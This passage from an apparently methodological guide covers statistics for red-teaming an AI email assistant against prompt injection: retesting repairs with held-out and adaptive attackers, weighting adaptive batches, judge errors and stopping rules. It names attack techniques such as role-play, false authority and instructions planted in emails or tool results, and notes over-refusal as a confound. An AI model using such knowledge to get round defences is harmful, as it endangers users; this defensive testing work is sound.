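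An attacker's success rate can also fall because the target refuses more of everything. The repaired model wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests on a test called XSTest, up from 7% for the version ARES started with. That increase is too small to explain the fall in discoveries, but testers should always check for one, because an email assistant that refused to read any mail would resist every planted instruction and still be useless.

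### Retesting with held-out techniques and fresh attackers

The email assistant's testers can tell these explanations apart by running three tests on the repaired version. They repeat the original batch, try attacks the developer has not seen, and bring in an attacker who does not know the earlier results.

Repeating the original batch shows whether the repair fixed the known failures and whether it broke anything that used to work. A low attack success rate on this repeat is only a minimum requirement. *AutoPI* replayed one successful attack in each of 351 scenarios after adding three different defences to the target agent. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked, depending on the defence. Damianakis and Psounis treat these rates as lower bounds because nobody had rewritten the attacks to get around the defences. The defences also reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks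 by 18 to 32 percentage points.

*Held-out* attacks are those that the testers keep from the developer until after the retest. These should include some new wordings of role-play, to test whether the repair covers the technique or only the texts in the training set. Twelve are enough to reveal a complete failure to generalise, because if role-play still worked 30% of the time, the chance of no successes in 12 independent attempts would be about 1%. But if the repair had reduced the rate to 5%, that chance would be 54%.

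The testers should also hold out whole techniques, in case the repair makes other attacks work better, as happened with one model in *Antares-Smaug*. *AutoPI* cites another case where training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The testers should hold out whole channels too. According to *AutoPI*, Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. The email assistant's developer could easily cause the same problem by training only on attacks that arrive in tool results.

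A held-out technique is most useful if it worked before the repair. If a technique fails in all 30 attempts before the repair and all 30 after it, the testers learn little about the repair. But holding out a technique that works leaves a known weakness in the assistant until the retest is over, so the testers should do this only before the assistant is in use.

Passing a held-out test does not guarantee that a defence will last. *AutoPI* describes SecAlign, a defence whose developers trained a model on two simple types of attack and reported that it also resisted stronger, unseen ones. Adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

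The testers therefore need a *fresh attacker*, a person or program that starts without the old results. If the attacker is a program, they should reset any weights or strategies it learned from the unrepaired assistant. A different language model is better still, since a reset copy of the old attacker may find the same strategies again. They should also run an informed attacker that is given details of the earlier failures and the repair, because it can look for small changes that get around the repair. Both attackers need the same attempt limit and feedback as the attacker in the first test, or the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the repair from the effect of different test conditions.

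| Result on the repaired assistant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Old attacks fail, but new role-play wordings work | the developer fixed particular texts |
| All role-play fails, but other techniques work | the developer fixed role-play only |
| Planned attacks fail, but an adaptive attacker succeeds | the attacker found a way around the repair |
| All attacks fail, and so do many harmless requests | the assistant refuses too much |

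After the retest, the testers should give the developer every attack that worked, including the held-out ones. Those attacks may become training data, so the testers will need new ones for the next version. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously tests its Gemini models with adaptive attacks. A small team can't test continuously, but before the first batch begins, it can set aside part of its budget for a retest.

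## Estimating failure rates when later batches depend on earlier results

The testers can't estimate how often attacks on the email assistant succeed by simply dividing successes by attempts, because they chose the second batch after seeing the results of the first.

Suppose they kept no coverage reserve and used the whole second batch on technique 3, role-play, and 72 of the 240 attempts succeeded.

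| | First batch | Second batch | Both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 9 of 30 | 72 of 240 | 81 of 270 (30%) |
| The other seven techniques | 3 of 210 | none tried | 3 of 210 (1.4%) |
| All | 12 of 240 (5%) | 72 of 240 (30%) | 84 of 480 (17.5%) |

The *pooled* rate, which combines the batches, is 17.5%, more than three times the first batch's 5%. Role-play succeeded 30% of the time in both batches. The pooled rate is higher only because role-play makes up 56% of all attempts, compared with 12.5% of those in the first batch. A third batch like the second would raise the pooled rate to 21.7%.

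### Weighting the techniques

The testers can remove the effect of their own choices by working out a rate for role-play and a rate for the other techniques, then averaging them with fixed weights. If all eight techniques count equally, the result is

$$\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{81}{270}+\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac{3}{210}=5.0\%$$

Equal weights describe an attacker who picks a technique at random. If real attackers used role-play 40% of the time, the same results would give an estimated failure rate of 12.9%. The weights are part of the threat model, so testers should set them before seeing any results.

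The second batch still improves the weighted estimate. If the attempts are independent, it lowers the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points. An evenly spread second batch would have lowered it only to 0.9, because most of the uncertainty came from role-play. More role-play attempts alone could not bring it below 0.7, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the other seven techniques. Correlation within cells makes all these standard errors somewhat larger.

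This kind of weighting needs *strata*, which are groups that the testers define before they know the results. The attempts in each group also have to represent that group equally well in both batches. If all 240 role-play attempts in the second batch were in English, the 30% would mostly reflect role-play in English, and the testers would have to weight by language too.

Weights cannot supply results for cells that nobody tried. The other seven techniques have 504 cells, and the campaign tried 42 of them. The weighted rate treats the remaining 462 as if they were like the 42, which is reasonable only if the testers chose the 42 at random. With the covering array, they can do this by numbering the languages and channels in random order before applying the rule. Each of the 576 cells then has a one-in-twelve chance of selection, so the first batch's average is *unbiased*, meaning it would be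 right on average over many repetitions of the campaign.

An unbiased average still doesn't show the failure rate in any particular untried cell. Weighting also can't account for a technique missing from the list, because that technique had no chance of being selected.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Some campaigns have no neat blocks, because a program picks every attempt at random with probabilities that change as results come in. Testers can then weight each attempt by the inverse of its chance of selection. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give this *inverse-probability estimator* for the success rate of option $w$:

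$$\hat Q(w)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb 1\{W_t=w\}}{e_t(w)}\,Y_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of attempts, $W_t$ is the technique used in attempt $t$, and $Y_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The indicator $\mathbb 1\{W_t=w\}$ is 1 if attempt $t$ used technique $w$ and 0 otherwise. The probability that the program would pick $w$ for attempt $t$, given all earlier results, is $e_t(w)$.

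A technique with a 5% chance of selection is chosen in one attempt in twenty on average, and each of those attempts counts twenty times. These two effects cancel, so the expected value of every term is the technique's true success rate. The estimator also divides by $T$, which is fixed in advance, whereas an ordinary success rate divides by the number of attempts on the technique, which depends on the earlier results.

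If a program planned the second batch with the epsilon-greedy rule and $\varepsilon=0.4$, it would pick role-play with probability 0.65 and each other technique with probability 0.05. Each role-play success would then add 0.08 percentage points to the average over all eight techniques, and each success with any other technique would add 1.04.

The weights become too large to manage when a program rarely explores. Thompson sampling would have picked each of the other techniques about 0.14% of the time, so one success with encoded text would add about 36 points to the estimated average. The estimates would be correct on average over many campaigns, but any single estimate would be nearly useless.

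Hadad and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from a prediction of each technique's success rate and using the inverse weights only to correct the prediction's errors. They also give less influence to attempts made when the technique had a small chance of selection. In large samples, the errors of the resulting estimate follow a normal distribution, so testers can calculate ordinary confidence intervals. Modeling success as a function of several factors at once requires a further adjustment. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021) provide one for logistic regression and similar models in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*.

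All of these methods need selection probabilities that are known and above zero. A program should log the probabilities with every attempt, since they are hard to reconstruct later. If testers look at the first batch and devote the whole second batch to role-play, the other techniques have no chance of selection, and that batch has no results from them to weight. The testers then have to rely on strata, with the first batch as their only evidence about those techniques.

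### Adaptive cluster sampling

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey rare animals. Most sites are empty, but a site with one animal often has more nearby, so surveyors want to search around every find. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, worked out how to do this and still estimate the total without bias. (This is Steven Thompson, and Thompson sampling takes its name from someone else.)

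The surveyors draw a random sample of sites. Whenever a site meets a condition, such as containing at least one animal, they add its neighbours to the sample. They then do the same for any added neighbour that meets the condition. In Thompson's illustration, an initial sample of 10 sites out of 400 grows to 45.

A group of connected sites that all meet the condition is a *network*, and finding any one of them leads to all the others. A site that does not meet the condition is a network of one. The unbiased estimate divides each network's total by the chance that the initial sample hits it. PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide to surveying contaminated land from a US national laboratory, gives the formulas:

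$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_k\frac{y_k^*}{\alpha_k},\qquad \alpha_k=1-\binom{N-x_k}{n_1}\Big/\binom{N}{n_1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sites, $n_1$ the size of the initial sample, $x_k$ the number of sites in network $k$, and $y_k^*$ the network's total. The sum leaves out empty sites that surveyors visited only because they were next to an occupied one.

For the email assistant, the sites are cells, and two cells can count as neighbours if they differ only in language. Suppose the testers try 48 of the 576 cells at random, and whenever an attack works, they try it in the other three languages. Suppose also, for simplicity, that only one combination of the other factors gives a successful attack, and that it works every time in all four languages. The true success rate is then 4/576, or 0.69%.

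| | Weakness found (29.5% of campaigns) | Weakness missed (70.5%) | Average over all campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes divided by attempts | about 7.8% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Thompson's estimate | 2.4% | 0% | 0.69% |

The ordinary rate is more than three times too high on average, because finding one success leads the campaign to others. Thompson's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true rate of 0.69%, but no single campaign would produce that figure, and the estimate from every campaign could still be far off.

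Thompson also compared the method's precision with a simple random sample's, using the same expected sample size. In one population, nearly all the objects were in two tight clusters, and the surveyors counted the objects in each plot. The method's variance was 7% to 36% of the random sample's, depending on the initial sample's size.

Red-teaming results are closer to another of his examples, in which surveyors recorded only whether a plot contained anything. With 10 initial plots, the adaptive method's variance was 1.7 times that of the random sample. The variances were equal at 50 plots, an eighth of the population, and the adaptive method's was about half as large at 100. An initial sample of 48 cells out of 576 is only a twelfth of the space. Testers should therefore follow up successful attacks to find more failures, and expect this to help little in estimating the overall rate.

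The simplest unbiased estimate uses only the initial sample. Thompson (1989), in *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, shows that this also holds when surveyors draw the initial sample separately from each stratum, as the email assistant's testers do with techniques. He warns that a find in one stratum can lead surveyors into another. The same happens if a tester reuses the business setting of a successful role-play attack in an attack that claims false authority. That attempt counts towards false authority, but the tester made it only because role-play had worked. Each attempt's record should therefore name any earlier attempt it came from.

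### Why the best technique does worse next time

Testers usually pick a technique for the second batch because it had the most successes in the first. Some of those successes were luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat.

Suppose all eight techniques work 5% of the time. With 30 attempts each, the most successful one will have 3.35 successes on average, an apparent rate of 11%. If the testers then use it 240 times, they can expect a rate of 5%. They could mistake the drop for an improvement in the assistant, but the first figure was too high because they picked the technique with the best result. They can avoid this *selection bias* by estimating the chosen technique's rate from the second batch alone.

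For role-play, the second batch gives 72 failures out of 240, or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 36%. The first batch also gave 30%, but this is a coincidence of the example, and testers should normally expect some decline. The second batch also needs new wordings, because reusing those that succeeded in the first batch would measure the success rate of those wordings instead of the rate for role-play in general.

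A second bias has the opposite effect, lowering estimated rates, and it affects techniques that nobody singled out. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, an experimenter tries two equally good options equally often in the first half of an experiment, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever did better. An option that starts unluckily gets few further trials to offset its poor early results, while one that starts luckily gets many trials that dilute its good ones. On average, each option's final estimated rate is therefore too low.

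The same thing happens with eight techniques that all work 5% of the time. If the whole second batch goes to the technique that did best in the first, and the testers combine both batches for each technique, that technique's estimated rate averages 5.7% and the others' average 4.1%. The equally weighted average of all eight is 4.3%, whereas the first batch alone would have given 5% on average.

The weighted 5.0% for the email assistant is at less risk of bias, because the bias arises only when luck affects the testers' choice, and role-play was so far ahead that different luck would rarely have changed it. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) reports a similar pattern for UCB1, a bandit rule that always picks the option with the highest success rate plus a bonus for having few trials. The bias is very small for a single clearly best option, but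 close to the size of the standard error when two or more options tie for best. By the paper's formula, going from 240 attempts to a million in the tied case would reduce the ratio of bias to standard error by only about 37%.

Wang and colleagues also show that rules which explore more produce less bias but yield fewer successes. UCB1 makes its choices without randomness, so inverse-probability weighting cannot correct its bias. They suggest subtracting the bias their formula predicts. Their results hold for very long experiments and may not hold for a few hundred attempts.

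### Stopping when the result looks good

The number of attempts can also depend on the results. Suppose a tester attacks until the first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts as the success rate. If the true rate is 5%, the reported rate will average 15.8%, because an early success can give a rate far above 5%, while a late one gives a rate less than 5 percentage points too low.

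A developer is tempted instead to stop while the failure rate looks low. Ordinary 95% intervals assume that the testers fixed the number of attempts beforehand. If they calculate an interval after each fifth of a long batch, the chance that at least one of the five intervals misses the true rate is about 14% instead of 5%. A developer who can stop at any of those points can choose one where the result is favorable.

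If the testers plan in advance to check the results a few times, they can use a higher confidence level for the interval at each check. With five checks and 99% intervals, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true failure rate is at most 5%. For 72 successes in 240 role-play attempts, the 99% interval is about 23% to 38%.

A *confidence sequence* allows testers to look after every attempt and stop whenever they like. It is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, that all contain the true rate together with at least 95% probability. For attempts that all have the same chance of success, a simple version keeps every rate $p$ for which

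$$(n+1)\binom{n}{s}p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}>0.05$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts so far and $s$ the number of successes. After 72 successes in 240 attempts, this gives 21% to 40%, compared with 25% to 36% for the ordinary interval.

*Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) notes that such intervals tend to be very wide in practice, and that many of them require limits on how extreme the data can be, which researchers often do not know. The second problem does not arise when each attempt either succeeds or fails. The extra width is acceptable if the testers want the freedom to stop at any time, but a team that always runs complete batches does not need to accept it.

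Testers who use a confidence sequence should still start it with the second batch, because it does not correct for choosing the best of eight techniques.

### Errors by the judge

So far, we have assumed that every recorded success is real. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, 240 attempts on an assistant that resists every attack will produce about 2.4 false successes.

A judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes could have produced all three of the first batch's successes outside role-play. In 210 failed attempts, it would produce about 2.1 false successes on average, and three or more 35% of the time. The true success rate for the other seven techniques, measured at 1.4%, could therefore be zero. Role-play's nine successes in 30 attempts are far too many for a 1% error rate to explain.

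Judge errors distort the results more when they are concentrated in one technique. Suppose the judge misreads garbled replies and wrongly flags 10% of the failed attacks that use encoded text. The first batch would show about three false successes for encoded text, enough to make it look promising. If the testers gave it 144 attempts in the second batch, the judge would wrongly flag about 14 more, which would seem to confirm the first result. Repeating the attack cannot expose the error as long as the same judge scores it.

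Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true success rate $\alpha$ and the measured one:

$$\mathbb E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Solving for $\alpha$ gives a correction:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

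With a measured rate of 5% and a TPR of 90%, the corrected rate is 4.5% if the FPR is 1% and 2.3% if it is 3%. Telling those two FPRs apart requires checking many failed attacks, since a judge with an FPR of 3% has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them.

When successes are rare, a person can more easily check all of them. The first batch has only 12, and checking them removes the false positives before they can influence the next batch. Missed successes are harder to find. If a person reads 60 of the 228 attempts that the judge rejected and finds no mistakes, the 228 could still include nine missed successes. For a batch of this size, it may be worth reading every attempt.

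Agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right. Two judges that each flag 5% of attempts at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when judges agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In Khandelwal's study, pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of verdicts, but kappa was slightly below zero. His target was so weak that the judges said it failed on nearly every attempt, so they would have agreed about as often by chance.

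Kappa is hard to interpret when one verdict is so common, and Khandelwal recommends looking at disagreements by category. His three judges never disagreed on reasoning tasks but disagreed on 33% of instruction-following tasks. Testers can use a breakdown like this to see where to check verdicts before they choose the next targets.

### What counts as a success

Judges can also differ because they apply different definitions of harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

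A comparison of eight judges covered 520 responses from each of two models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator counted as successes. To estimate the success rate, testers with limited time should therefore run two or more judges and read the responses on which the judges disagree.

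The choice of judge even changed which model looked weaker.

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The difference under the HarmBench classifier could be due to chance after allowing for the number of comparisons, but the difference under OpenAI Moderation was too large for that. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

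Some of the disagreement came from mistakes, such as OpenAI Moderation counting refusals as successes, and some from differing views of what success means. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. The story met the request but could hardly mislead anyone, and the judges disagreed on whether it counted as a success. Wan and colleagues recommend that testers state how much weight they give to compliance and how much to likely harm. Their human labels come from one annotator, so they are useful for comparison but not definitive.

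If the email assistant drafts a message that forwards a private contract and then asks the user to confirm, the attacker has partly succeeded. Testers can reasonably count this as a failure by the assistant or not, but they need to decide before the first batch. If they change the rule between batches, they should rescore the saved records of the first batch. Otherwise, the effect of the new rule will look like a change in the assistant.

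### Comparing two systems

Suppose another company runs the same first batch on its own email assistant and also gets 12 successes, but only one or two with each technique. No technique stands out, so its testers spread the second batch evenly across the techniques and get 12 more successes, for a total of three with each.

| Measure | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 17.5% | 5% |
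| All techniques weighted equally | 5% | 5% |
| Most successful technique | 30% | 5% |

A reader might conclude from the pooled rates that the first assistant is 3.5 times as easy to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues set out when such a conclusion would be justified. Their argument has four steps:

1. A claim that one system is safer than another goes beyond the attacks that the testers happened to try.
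2. An attack success rate supports such a claim only as an estimate of some underlying probability, which depends on the threat model and on how the testers count successes.
3. The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which the paper calls *conceptual coherence*.
4. Each success rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability, which the paper calls *measurement validity*.

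If the last two conditions hold, the comparison is meaningful.

The first step is hard to dispute, since 17.5% and 5% correctly describe what happened in the two campaigns. But customers choosing between the assistants care about future attacks, which will differ from the 480 that each team tried.

For the second and third steps, Chouldechova and colleagues point to a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The study counted the first method as successful on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, but it judged the second on a single response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The two rates therefore estimated different probabilities, so comparing them could not show which method was better.

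The pooled rates of the two email assistants have the same fault. The first rate applies to an attacker who uses role-play 56% of the time, and the second to one who uses it 12.5% of the time. The testers' decisions produced both mixes, so neither represents a real attacker. With equal weights, the two rates refer to the same attacker, and the assistants look equally safe. For an attacker who knows each assistant's weakest point, the failure rates are 30% and 5%, so the first assistant is much worse. Both comparisons are coherent, and the choice between them depends on which attackers the customer expects.

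Measurement validity can fail even if both teams use the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers break half the time, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge misses more successful attacks on one system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other. Adaptation can create such a difference between the email assistants. If the judge tends to mistake harmless play-acting for a real failure, that error could occur 270 times on the first assistant and 60 times on the second. The testers should measure the judge's errors separately for each assistant and each technique.

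The attacks also have to represent the goals in the threat model. In a published set of ten "harmful" requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly violate the policy that the set was meant to test. In adaptive campaigns, the quality of the attacks can also come to differ between teams. The first team wrote 240 role-play attacks after studying nine that had worked, while the second team wrote its later role-play attacks with at most two examples. The first team's attacks were probably better, so part of the gap between 30% and 5% may be due to the attackers.

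Few comparisons may meet these conditions in full, but the paper presents them only as sufficient for a meaningful comparison. An invalid measurement can still support a conclusion if the direction of its error is known. For example, suppose the first team's role-play attacks had been better written than the second team's but had still succeeded less often. That would be good evidence that the first assistant resists role-play better. The paper also exempts red teaming that only aims to show that a failure exists, since one verified successful attack is enough for that.

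The two companies have one fair comparison, because both ran the same first batch. Each assistant failed in 12 of 240 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so one assistant could be considerably weaker than the other. To narrow the interval, each team can run the attacks that the other developed in its second batch. This would also show how much of the first assistant's 30% failure rate comes from the assistant and how much from the attacks.

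## Deciding when to stop and what to report

The email assistant's testers will stop after the 480 attempts they planned, but reaching that number won't show whether they have tested enough. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was sufficient or how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. The individual security researcher decided, mostly from experience.

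### Four stopping rules

Testers can avoid this by choosing a rule before the first batch.

| Stop when | For the email assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the budget runs out | after 480 attempts | ignores what remains undiscovered |
| coverage reaches a goal | after trying all 504 triples | one failed attempt per triple is weak evidence |
| new failure types become rare | after 100 attempts in a row without one | depends on where the testers looked |
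| the estimated remaining risk is low | when the next attempt has less than a 1% chance of revealing a new type | depends on how the testers chose the attempts |

With a fixed budget, the results don't affect when the testers stop, so ordinary confidence intervals remain valid. With a coverage goal, the testers know beforehand that they need at least 48 attempts to cover all pairs and at least 192 to cover all triples, but they should also set a minimum number of attempts per technique.

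A run of attempts that reveals no new failure types is weak evidence that new types have become rare enough to stop testing. If every attempt has a 1.7% chance of revealing a new type, 100 attempts will reveal none about 19% of the time. Testers can also produce such a run by using all 100 attempts on a weakness they already know.

The rule works better for fuzzers, which run so many inputs that the rate of discovery is easier to measure. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of a program's code in 15 minutes. A red-teaming campaign that finds seven failure types in 240 attempts has too few discoveries to measure such a rate well.

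### The Good-Turing estimate

To estimate the remaining risk, the testers first group their successful attempts into *failure types*, so that attempts of the same type count as the same weakness. Suppose the nine role-play successes from the first batch belong to four types, which occurred 4, 2, 2 and 1 times, and each of the other three successes belongs to a type of its own. The testers have then seen seven types, four of them only once.

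The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{4}{240}\approx1.7\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of attempts. To see why this works, pick any of the 240 attempts and pretend that it came last. It would have revealed a new type only if no other attempt showed the same type, which is true of four attempts. The method goes back to the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War.

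*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", applied the estimate to software testing. An ecologist who catches insects in a forest will miss many rare species, and the species caught only once or twice give the best indication of how many were missed. In STADS, each test input corresponds to an insect and each kind of program behaviour to a species.

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a program that reads image files and counted the different paths that inputs took through its code.

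| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Good-Turing estimate | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The number of attempts since the last new failure type is an unreliable sign of whether discovery is slowing, because it depends on a single discovery. The time since the last new path has the same problem. Böhme found that it could change by up to four orders of magnitude several times a minute. A tester who looked only at that time would conclude that discovery had sped up when new paths had become about nine times rarer.

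The Good-Turing estimate is steadier, but the email assistant's testers have far less data than a fuzzer. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error when attempts are independent. With $f_2$ as the number of types seen exactly twice, here two, it gives approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\left[\frac{2f_2}{n}+\frac{f_1}{n}\left(1-\frac{f_1}{n}\right)\right]}\approx1.2\text{ percentage points}$$

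An estimate of 1.7% with an error of this size cannot show that the risk is below 1%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide the failure types. Counting all 12 successes as different types would give an estimate of 12/240, or 5%, while counting them all as one type would give zero. The testers therefore need to write down a rule for grouping successes before they see the results. For example, two successes could count as the same type if the same technique and pretext led to the same harmful action.

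Judging errors can also raise the estimate, because a false success is likely to look like a type of its own. If a person finds that the three successes outside role-play were all false, the estimate falls to 0.4%. The testers can rerun these attacks, but they should leave the reruns out of the count. Otherwise, a successful rerun would make a type seen once count as seen twice, which would lower the estimate even though nobody had searched anywhere new.

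### How many types remain

The *Chao1* estimate uses the same counts to estimate the total number of types, including those nobody has seen. A version adjusted for small counts gives

$$\hat S=S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}=7+\frac{4\cdot3}{2\cdot3}=9$$

where $S$ is the number of types seen so far. The version in Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* adds $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ instead, which gives 11. With so few successes, the choice of formula changes the number of missing types from two to four.

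Chao1 can also underestimate the total even when there is plenty of data. In Böhme's week-long run, the figures at 24 hours imply a total of about 5,200 paths, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

The testers can use Chao1 to judge whether more attempts are worthwhile. If $u$ is the estimated number of unseen types, each of them has a chance of about $c=f_1/(nu+f_1)$ of turning up in any one attempt. The number that the testers can expect to find in $m$ more attempts is

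$$u\left(1-(1-c)^m\right)$$

If two to four types remain unseen, 96 more attempts would reveal about one of them and 240 would reveal about two, provided the testers spread the attempts as they did in the first batch. Such forecasts miss sudden changes. Ten minutes into the week-long run, Böhme's fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%.

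### Why a targeted batch lowers the estimate

Suppose the testers use the whole second batch on role-play and find only the four role-play types they already know. They had seen one of those types only once before and now see it again, which leaves three types they have seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 1.7% to 3/480, or 0.6%, even though the testers have learned nothing new about the other seven techniques.

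The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the attempts are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, because only then is each equally likely to have come last. Here the last 240 attempts all used role-play because of earlier results, so they don't meet this assumption. Chao1 now gives ten types under either formula, so the smaller of its two estimates has risen, while the Good-Turing estimate has fallen.

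The testers can correct for this by making separate estimates for role-play and for the other seven techniques, as they did for success rates. Three types appeared exactly once in the 210 attempts with the other techniques, which gives an estimate of 1.4%. There were none in the 270 role-play attempts, so the estimate there is zero. With all eight techniques weighted equally, the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is 1.25%, twice the uncorrected figure.

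A coverage reserve can legitimately lower the estimate. If the testers had kept a reserve of 96 and found no new types, the other seven techniques would have had 294 attempts in total. If each of the three types was still known from only one success, the weighted estimate would be 0.9%.

### Adaptive bias in fuzzing

Feedback introduces an error into such estimates that fuzzing researchers call *adaptive bias*. A *greybox* fuzzer makes variants of inputs that reached new code. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that each input the fuzzer keeps for this purpose changes the distribution from which it draws later inputs. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign, while the estimate still reflects the earlier, less effective inputs.

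Böhme's original study of STADS found reasonably small errors for a fuzzer of this kind. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop while the true risk is still too high, and reaching the intended level might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

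Feedback leads a greybox fuzzer towards new behaviour, but in a targeted red-teaming batch it can lead testers back to a weakness they already know, as it did with the email assistant. The 0.6% estimate is too low for an attack chosen evenly from all eight techniques, and it may be too high for another role-play attempt.

Liyanage and colleagues reduce adaptive bias in fuzzing by shuffling the results within short stretches of a campaign, during which the distribution changed little. On four of five programs, their forecasts of the rate of new coverage had at most about a tenth of an existing method's error. Shuffling can't help the email assistant's testers, because it doesn't provide results for techniques the second batch never used.

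Good-Turing can also overestimate the risk when one test reveals several things. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, count the tests that contain something seen only once, rather than the things themselves. In their example of five tests, six pieces of code are each reached by only one test, and three of the tests contain all six. The usual estimate is 6/5, which is impossible for a probability, and theirs is 3/5. In their experiments, a tester who relied on the usual estimate would waste seven times as much time before stopping. For the email assistant, this matters when one attack causes several failures, such as deleting an email and then giving a false summary of the inbox.

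The opposite error can occur because the first batch made five attempts in each cell. Suppose every cell had its own failure type and every attempt there produced it. The first batch would then find 48 types, each five times. No type would have occurred only once, so the estimate would be zero, even though every untried cell would contain a new type.

Testers can guard against this by treating each cell as one observation. If the seven types from the first batch occurred in seven different cells, one type in each, then 7 of the 48 cells contain a type found nowhere else, so the estimated chance that five attempts in a new cell will reveal a new type is about 15%.

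The coverage reserve provides a more direct check, because the testers can count how many of its attempts reveal a new type. If none of 96 does, the chance that another reserve attempt would find one could still be as high as 3.1%, at 95% confidence. With 144 attempts, the limit is 2.1%. To get it below 1%, the testers would need 299 reserve attempts without a new type, which is more than the whole second batch. These limits hold however the testers chose their targeted attempts, as long as they chose the reserve cells at random and the results are roughly independent.

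### A bound on undiscovered defects

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use the same fraction to decide when software is ready for release. They divide the number of defects reported only once during pre-release trials by the total number of reports, and present the result as an upper bound on the share of users who will encounter a defect that testing missed. They suggest testing until this bound falls below the risk the developer will accept.

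The estimate is an upper bound on the true risk only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true risk 27.7%. These averages are close because the estimate from 25 reports equals, on average, the true risk after 24. But the estimate was at least as high as the true risk in only 53% of samples, so a developer who has run one test and wants a limit that is usually right has to add a margin for chance.

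The method requires independent encounters by real users, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested it only on simulated data. The email assistant's attempts are deliberate attacks spread over a grid, so 1.7% is not the share of users who will meet a new failure. Logs from a trial with real users could supply suitable data on accidental failures but would be less useful for attacks, because one attacker who finds a rare weakness can use it against many people.

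The bound also applies only to the current version of the software. Suppose the assistant often stops working before it reaches the end of a long document. If the developer fixes this, the assistant will start to read instructions hidden at the end, and users may encounter failures that nobody could have reported before.

### What a clean result proves

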